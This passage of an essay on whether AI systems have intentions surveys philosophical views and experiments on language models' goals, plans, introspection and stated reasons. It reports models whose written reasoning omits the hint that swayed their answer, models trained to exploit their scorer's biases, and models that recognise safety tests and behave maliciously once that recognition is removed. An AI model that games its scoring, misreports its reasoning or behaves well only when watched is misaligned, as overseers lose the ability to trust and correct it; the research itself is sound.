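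Moral responsibility also requires more than intentional action. List thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible. He thinks that AI systems could in principle become responsible if they acquired that capacity. Keshet denies that language models can be responsible and places responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Both views imply that any present system that lacks moral understanding is not responsible. They would differ about a machine that understood moral reasons and acted on them, if its states were meaningful only to people.

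### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just its owner. Arguments that agency gives a system moral status usually rely on desire. If a system acts intentionally, it has desires or something like them. On one theory of well-being, a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants and worse when it doesn't. A system with desires would then have interests, and we should take them into account. In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that AI systems might soon be conscious or have a robust form of agency, and that either might be enough for moral status.

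The weak point is the step from desires to interests. The desires that explain a machine's behaviour are states that represent a goal and help to bring it about. It does not follow that failing to reach the goal is bad for the machine. Goldstein and Levinstein, who mention the theory, add that something more may be necessary, such as consciousness. List's conditions and Dung's test do not check for consciousness. List holds that a system could have free will without experiencing anything, and Dung says it is conceivable that an unconscious being could have the fullest kind of agency. We can therefore use their tests to study agency without first solving the problem of consciousness, but passing them leaves open whether a system is conscious.

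If List and Pettit are right, organised groups such as charities have beliefs and goals of their own and act on them. But if a charity's trustees close it down, most people would not think the trustees had wronged the charity, as opposed to the people it employs or helps. Someone who thinks agency is enough for moral status must either accept that the charity has moral status or explain what an AI system has that the charity lacks. They could point to a more unified mind, or to the ability to reflect on its own goals, but they would then be relying on something more than intentional action.

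Failing the test doesn't show that a being lacks moral status either. A newborn probably does not act for reasons, and a rat that presses a lever out of habit may not be acting intentionally, but it is still wrong to hurt them.

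## Measuring intention in artificial systems

Arguments about whether AI systems have intentions often depend on what a system would do in a slightly different situation, or on what happens inside it. Researchers can investigate both by experiment. They can change the system's situation and check whether it behaves differently. They can also look inside it for states that serve some of the functions of an intention, or compare the reasons it gives with what caused its answer.

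### Getting the outcome for free

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts in terms of what the agent would do if it could have the outcome without the action. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

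Their example is Alice, who waters her plants but wouldn't want to if they were sure to grow anyway. To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose healthy plants are worth 10 to Alice, the effort of watering takes away 2, and wetting the patio, which watering also does, takes away 1. Watering is then worth 7 and not watering is worth 0. If the plants were sure to grow, not watering would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 7, so Alice intends the plants to grow. If instead the patio were sure to get wet, not watering would be worth −1, which is still worse than 7, so she doesn't intend to wet the patio.

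In simplified symbols, the condition is:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

Here a is the action the agent chose, a′ is an alternative, o is the outcome, U is the value to the agent, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability. For Alice and her plants, the condition is 7 ≤ 10.

People often act for several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues extend the definition to groups of outcomes. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people (worth 4 to her), to look good to her friends (3) and to pay less tax (3). The donation costs her 5, so giving is worth 5 overall. If she could have any one of these benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth at most 4, so she would still give, and no single benefit meets the condition. Any two together do, since having both without giving would be worth at least 6. The definition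 counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a group that meets the condition but would no longer meet it if any outcome were removed. All three benefits therefore count as intended, but getting the charity's newsletter does not, because it adds nothing to any group.

A similar rule excludes lucky results. Imagine a program that recommends videos and tries to maximise the time people spend watching. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the program benefits but doesn't intend this, because the user would have fallen asleep whatever it recommended. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that, on their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own picture of the world.

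The definition captures the purpose of an action better than it captures a choice between equally good options. The delivery robot follows the canal although the high street is just as quick. Under the definition, it intends to follow the canal when that choice is compared with staying at the depot, because it would not need to set off if the parcel were going to travel along the canal anyway. But it intends nothing when the comparison is with taking the high street, which was already just as good without any outcome being guaranteed. The definition therefore leaves out the settling of choices between equally good options, which Bratman thought was largely what intentions were for.

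Ward and colleagues state that their notion of intention is distinct from intentional action and from intentions for the future. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. But most of the people Knobe asked about the chairman would probably say that Bob destroyed it intentionally. A company whose system caused harm could therefore use the definition to argue that the system did not aim at the harm, but not to rule out that the system caused it intentionally.

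### Testing game players and chatbots

To apply this definition directly, we would need to know what an agent believes and values, which is hard to find out for a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If so, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and prefers one policy to another only when it is strictly better.

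One of their tests uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it had not been heading there to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, would have been hard to tell apart from the first on the original levels. But it stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

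Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user said they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

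In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana". This is some evidence of means-end reasoning, one of the things Bratman expected plans to prompt.

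The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added to the same request that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this all along, but the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

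As a further control, the experimenter could have the user say that they do *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4, rather than the guarantee, would explain the refusal. The heart attack test needs the same control, since mentioning an ambulance might change the answer even if none were coming.

Even a careful version of the test cannot always identify the reason for which an agent acted. Larry, from the earlier example, wants both a haircut and a cream soda, but goes to the barber only for the haircut. Either desire alone might still have been enough to get him out of the house. In that case, he would still go out for the soda if someone offered to cut his hair at home, and for the haircut if someone brought him a soda. He would stay at home only if he could have both there. By the behavioural definition, he therefore intends to get both, although only the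 desire for a haircut moved him.

### Intention scores

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a different behavioural measure, for use after an accident. It compares what a machine did with the most and the least it could have done to bring the accident about. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops the method further. Let P be the probability that a car, driving as it does, will hit a pedestrian. Let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted way of driving would give. Two quantities follow:

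Agency = Pmax − Pmin

Intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Suppose a driver trying to hit a pedestrian would succeed 90 per cent of the time, the most careful driver would hit them 10 per cent of the time, and this car would hit them 70 per cent of the time. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the road were icy, the agency might be close to zero. A high quotient would then mean little, because no driver could do much to change the chance of a collision.

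Cano Córdoba tried the method on a simulated collision at a crossing, where a parked truck blocked the car's view and a puddle made the road slippery. The car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could. A quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the agency was at least 0.5. In the original collision, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. The method therefore generated variations of the scene, with a less slippery road, a clear view or a more cautious pedestrian. The table shows the results for this car and for two others, one that ignored the pedestrian and one that drove cautiously.

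| Driver | Scenes analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

These results match the drivers' design. However, Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and notes that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements.

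The score also cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. By starting the fire, Bob makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as he can, so he would get the highest possible score for it. The definition from Ward and colleagues handles this case better because it depends on what Bob gains from the destruction.

Cano Córdoba discusses a further problem, which arises because the method does not model beliefs. A car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would score highly for intentional speeding wherever the limit is 30, although it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this result, reasoning that such a fault is equivalent to intentional speeding for other road users. That is a sensible standard for accountability, but it leaves out the car's mistaken belief, which we would cite to explain why it speeds.

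The thesis also defines commitment. Roughly, an agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the goal remains possible but not yet certain. This captures the persistence Bratman expected of intentions, but an agent that recalculated its route at every step, and so never settled on a plan, could also meet the condition.

### A map and a plan in a grid

The misread speed limit suggests that we should judge a system's actions against how it represents the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave it text versions of square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square.

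The model chose good moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, fetching the useless key is rather like a slip caused by habit, such as brushing one's teeth after going to the bathroom for nail scissors.

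They then looked for a representation of the grid inside the model. As in the Othello experiment, they trained a second program, called a probe, to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On average, it located the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

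The researchers found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were bad in the real grid would have been good in the grid the model seemed to represent. These moves are like the left turn of the driver who wrongly believes that the road to Katmandu goes left. Some of them are bound to fit the decoded grid by coincidence, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the probe had probably recovered only a rough copy of whatever the model was using.

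Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model had written any reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5 per cent. The decoder got the first five moves all right at most 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with activations from before the reasoning than from after it. The model therefore seems to have had some information about a route in advance, but reasoning made the next step easier to decode and the later steps harder. A plan in Bratman's sense should keep the later steps available, since other decisions depend on them.

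None of this shows that the model used the map or the route, because a probe can find information that plays no part in producing behaviour. The evidence that either one affected the model's choices is weak. When the researchers edited activations to move the agent or the goal, the choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Editing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect.

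### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The evidence of a causal role is stronger for rhyming. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Since language models add only a word or part of a word at a time, Claude might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, since "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit"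 or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

In this experiment, the model represents a word before writing it, and that representation helps to produce the word and shapes the steps that lead up to it. This is much of what an intention for the future does. But "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break. Someone with two candidate words in mind has not yet decided between them, so the features may be closer to options under consideration than to an intention. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model would keep "rabbit" if a slightly better word became available. The philosopher Iwan Williams finds that representations in language models resemble human intentions in many respects but differ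 in important ones.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activations at a single position at the end of a new first line. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". Gemma 2 9B favoured the ending "every trick" without the change and "sun and rain" with it.

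After this change, most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. To check whether the models had also chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. The models still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues found something similar when models answered questions. After a change that favoured an answer such as "heart" over "eye", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

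Some of these results can be explained without a plan stored at the line break. Changing the activations at the word "brick" may make the model treat that word as if it rhymed with "pain", and the model could then use the altered word as it writes the second line. In Gemma 2 9B, the parts of the network that carry the rhyme do continue to attend to the last word of the first line, as well as to the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that they could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma 3 27B, relied on that information when it wrote. The evidence that a model keeps track of a rhyme as it writes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it chooses one before it starts the line.

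### Recognising an output as one's own

For Anscombe, acting intentionally involves knowing what one is doing without observing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested something related. The experimenters made it look as if the model had answered with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. When they repeated the test but injected a representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional.

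Because the text was the same in both versions, the model cannot have judged only by rereading it and must have relied on its earlier internal states. Like Anscombe, the study requires that self-knowledge not rest on observing what one has said. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

But the model was wrong to accept "bread", because the experimenters had put the word there and the injected state had not caused it. The model seems to have treated a matching earlier state as a sign that the output was its own, which is close to how Daniel Wegner thought people come to feel that they are acting. The judgement also came after the answer and did not guide it. So the experiment shows that a model can consult a record of what it was about to say, but not that it has practical knowledge, which shapes the action as it happens.

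The ability is also "highly unreliable and context-dependent", according to the researchers. In another experiment, they injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and only when the injection had the right strength and location. In 100 trials with no injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one.

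Anthropic's later study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. For each word, the researchers found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. They could then see which words a model was ready to output while it was writing something else. These included "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it.

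The researchers call these signatures of the models' intentions. They are useful warnings, but an intention has more definite content than a single word. We cannot tell from "trick" whether the model intends to deceive the user, expects the user to deceive it, or recognises the code as the kind that deceives people.

The same study includes an experiment that bears more directly on Anscombe's question "Why?" The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the representations added by the training, most of the improvement disappeared. This suggests that what a model does and what it would say about it can depend on the same internal states, much as they do in someone who acts on the reason they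 would give.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Models do not always accurately describe how they reach their answers. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Researchers at Anthropic found that it had computed the approximate size of the total along one path and the last digit along another, then combined them. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People learn this method at school, and the model had presumably learned to describe it from text that people wrote.

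Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning, like an explanation given afterwards, may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably made the difference. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

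The experiment applies Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason. A model's written reasoning may contain good grounds for choosing A, just as Larry's desire for cream soda is a good ground for going to the barber. If the model would have chosen B without the hint, those grounds do not fully explain its choice. The hint might have been the model's reason, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But the hint might also have influenced the model without being a consideration it acted on, as the position of the socks on the table influenced the shoppers.

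Maar and colleagues connect such cases with planning. If a model writes an argument to justify an answer that something else has led it to, it must represent the answer in some way before it begins the argument. The argument then leads up to the answer as the second line of a couplet leads up to its rhyme. In that case, the written reasoning serves to justify the answer rather than to find it.

In other cases, written reasoning does seem to help determine what a model does. In the grid experiment, the model's next move was much easier to decode after it had reasoned than before. We therefore cannot assume either that a model's stated reasons are its real ones or that they are invented. A hint test can provide evidence either way for a particular kind of question, because it compares what the model writes with what affects its answer.

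### Why behaviour and internal states need each other

Friedman and Duede objected in 2026 that methods for looking inside a system are too fragile to support claims about its mind unless behaviour grounds them. The rhyming studies illustrate the worry, since activations alone do not show that a model has a plan. The researchers at Anthropic had good grounds for calling the "rabbit" feature a plan because suppressing it changed what the model wrote. The word "plan" would be misleading for the models in which Ma and Rui could read a rhyme at the line break but found that it made no difference. The results also depend on the model, the layer and the strength of the intervention, so failing to find an intention in one place is weak evidence that there is none.

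Behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goals either. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not the goal. A system with harmful goals may also behave well during a test because this serves those goals. The study of verbalizable representations offers some support for the second possibility. During safety tests, the words that models were disposed to say sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the models recognised the tests as tests. When the researchers removed these representations, some models behaved maliciously in ways they had not before.

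The two kinds of evidence are most useful when the same experiment produces both. In the "banana" test, researchers could look for an internal state that represents getting the user to say the word, and check whether suppressing it stops the hints. They could then have the user say "banana" and check whether the state fades as the hinting stops. If both checks succeeded, the state would represent an outcome, affect behaviour and respond to success, which is better evidence of an aim than either a change of wording or a successful probe alone.

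Testing for a plan would require further tests. Suppose a coding agent has chosen one of two equally good formats for storing a program's data. Researchers could make the other format slightly better and see whether the agent keeps its choice. They could also request a feature that works only with the other format and see whether the agent detects the conflict. If editing the internal state that represents the chosen format changed the agent's behaviour in both tests, that state would be doing much of what Bratman thought intentions do. Researchers would still have to check how the state produced these effects, since a state with the right content can cause the right behaviour in the wrong way.
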